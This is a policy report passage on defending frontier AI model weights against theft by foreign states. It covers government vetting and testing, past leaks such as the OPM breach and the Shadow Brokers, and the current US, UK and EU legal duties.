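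Governments also learn of specific plots. An agency that has penetrated a foreign intelligence service may know which company that service is targeting and which employee it hopes to recruit. The FBI allegedly warned Twitter that it had a Chinese agent on its payroll, which the company might never have discovered alone. Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as their second most important priority. Their first was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which only a government can carry out.

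The third case is adversary testing, because commercial testers can't lawfully tap a cable abroad and few have a stock of zero-days. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to attack important AI systems every three months. They would use zero-days, break-ins, deception and stolen insider passwords, and the companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. A developer would learn far more from such tests than from an ordinary audit. But the agencies might hold back their best tools, because using a zero-day in a test reveals it to a company that would want the flaw fixed.

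Only a government can prosecute, impose sanctions or retaliate. Prosecution deters employees more than it deters foreign intelligence officers, who rarely enter a country where police could arrest them. Ding's sentence of less than a year is also a small penalty compared with what a stolen training method could be worth.

Nevo's sprint would combine these powers. The White House would coordinate the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, the NSA and other bodies. They would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and finally build full-scale sites. The government would own the sites and companies would help to operate them, as contractors operate the US national laboratories. Other parts of the plan cover chips, software, staff and supply chains. The aim is to have the defences ready without yet requiring anyone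 to use them.

Supply chains are a good reason to involve the state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, reports that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components. A single developer can inspect what it buys, but it can't see every shipment or create a domestic industry. A government could do more, though replacing those components would take years.

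A smaller public-private arrangement already exists. A 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services put Anthropic's Claude on the Defense Department's classified networks, where it was one of very few approved language models until a dispute broke out (Fortune, 2026). The deal shows that a private model can run in a government-approved environment, but not that the environment would withstand an OC5 operation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that even a heavily fortified government project would have to invent defences against attacks specific to AI.

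### Secrets that governments have lost

Governments have lost some of their most valuable secrets. The 22 million security clearance files on Aschenbrenner's list were stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management, which disclosed the theft in 2015. American officials blamed China. Many of the files were SF-86 forms, on which people list their relatives, debts, foreign contacts and drug use. The thieves also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

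The theft was from a personnel office with poor security, so it is weak evidence about how well the NSA would guard a model. It is better evidence about the risks of vetting, because a file on everyone who can reach the weights would help an intelligence service choose whom to bribe or threaten, whether a government or a company kept the file.

Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and was working for an NSA contractor when he copied the documents he leaked in 2013. The people who vetted him did not foresee this, and the agency's controls did not prevent it.

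Three years later, an unknown group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The GRU used EternalBlue a month later in the NotPetya attack, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The public still doesn't know how the tools got out. The case resembles what AI companies fear, because a capable state lost a powerful tool it had made, and its enemies then used it.

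In 2016, a CIA employee stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. An internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had put building new tools ahead of security. The review also concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if the employee had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them. It is hard to know whether anyone has stolen a frontier model because such a theft could go unnoticed in the same way.

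As with companies, the public hears more about lost secrets than kept ones, so these cases don't give a failure rate. But they do show that moving a model into government hands wouldn't be enough to make it safe. Two of the four losses came from insiders the state had cleared, and the NSA already had the isolated networks and guarded buildings that AI developers are now considering.

### Who would be shut out, and who would be in charge

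American security clearances normally require citizenship, and many people who build AI in the United States are foreigners. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that in 2022, 38% of the top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. First degrees are only a rough guide to citizenship, and a conference-based sample differs from one company's staff. Even so, admitting only cleared Americans would exclude a large share of researchers, some of whom would probably go to work for rivals. The SL5 Standard leaves the screening of non-Americans an open question.

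A government that owns the building could also decide which models run, who may use them and which customers have to wait. It could use a model for surveillance without the knowledge of the public or most of the company's staff. A developer might accept this in exchange for protection from theft by another state, but it would then depend on the government protecting it. Nevo's proposal reduces this problem by letting companies use government tools in their own buildings, but doesn't remove it, because the state would own his full-scale sites.

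Developers outside the United States have a harder choice. Mistral, a French AI company, could ask the French services for help, but France has fewer resources than the countries that can mount OC5 operations. If Mistral asked the NSA to test its defences, it would reveal its weaknesses to a foreign service that has spied on allies. Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to an American company, so it would have to satisfy two governments. Chinese developers presumably face American operations and would look to Beijing for help, although Beijing can also order them to hand over what they have.

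There are partial solutions between leaving companies alone and putting the state in charge. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Need | What a company can do | What a state adds | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Interviews and private records | Intelligence and police files | A law letting companies request checks, as nuclear plants do |
| Warnings | Share incidents with rivals | Reports from its own spies | Cleared staff at each company |
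| Testing | Hire commercial attackers | State methods and zero-days | Joint tests with agreed limits |
| Encryption devices | Buy certified commercial ones | Devices approved for secrets | Government contracts that give access |
| Secure buildings | Build them and certify its own work | Independent accreditation | State inspectors in private buildings |
| Punishment | Dismiss or sue | Arrests, sanctions, retaliation | None; this needs a state |

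The claim that only governments can close the gap is therefore only partly true. No company can search intelligence files or threaten a foreign state. But most of the work in both 2026 designs is engineering that the developer has to do itself, such as removing spare copies of the weights and checking code. A government could order that work but would probably struggle to do it without the company's engineers.

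### What the law requires now

Most of what governments do about developers' security is advice. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a draft analysis of gaps in the protection of AI data centres, with basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's commentary, it responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security sites. NIST (2026) also put the SL5 Task Force and RAND on the programme of a workshop on the subject. The agencies' September advisory on distillation is also only advice. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, part of NIST, test models under voluntary agreements, mostly for what the models can do rather than whether a spy could steal them.

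US and British laws against stealing trade secrets for foreign states bind the thief, but they do not require developers to defend themselves. The US Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years for obtaining them for a foreign power.

Congress has done more to protect the AI that the government buys than the AI industry as a whole. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI that contractors supply, which would bind those companies through their contracts. It also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states. A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for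 testing, but it is not law. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends bringing AI data centres under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, or setting up a voluntary system to share intelligence with them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, imposes the most specific American duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they secure unreleased model weights, and follow what they have written. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by honestly describing modest protection. Theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft by an intelligence service that caused neither would not be reportable. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New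 York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could help if the company let it test defences against spies. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

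The European Union's AI Act imposes the strongest duty on paper. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty also covers American companies that offer such models in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

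The Act does not specify whether "adequate" protection means protection against criminals or against China's best hackers. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to name the attackers they intend to withstand, who must include insiders, and to report serious breaches, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. It is unclear how Anthropic's commitment to the code fits with its decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers.

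Britain has no comparable duty for frontier developers. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and its code of practice on the cyber security of AI is voluntary. A British developer that protected its weights poorly would break data protection law if users' personal data leaked, but it might break no law if a foreign service stole only the weights.
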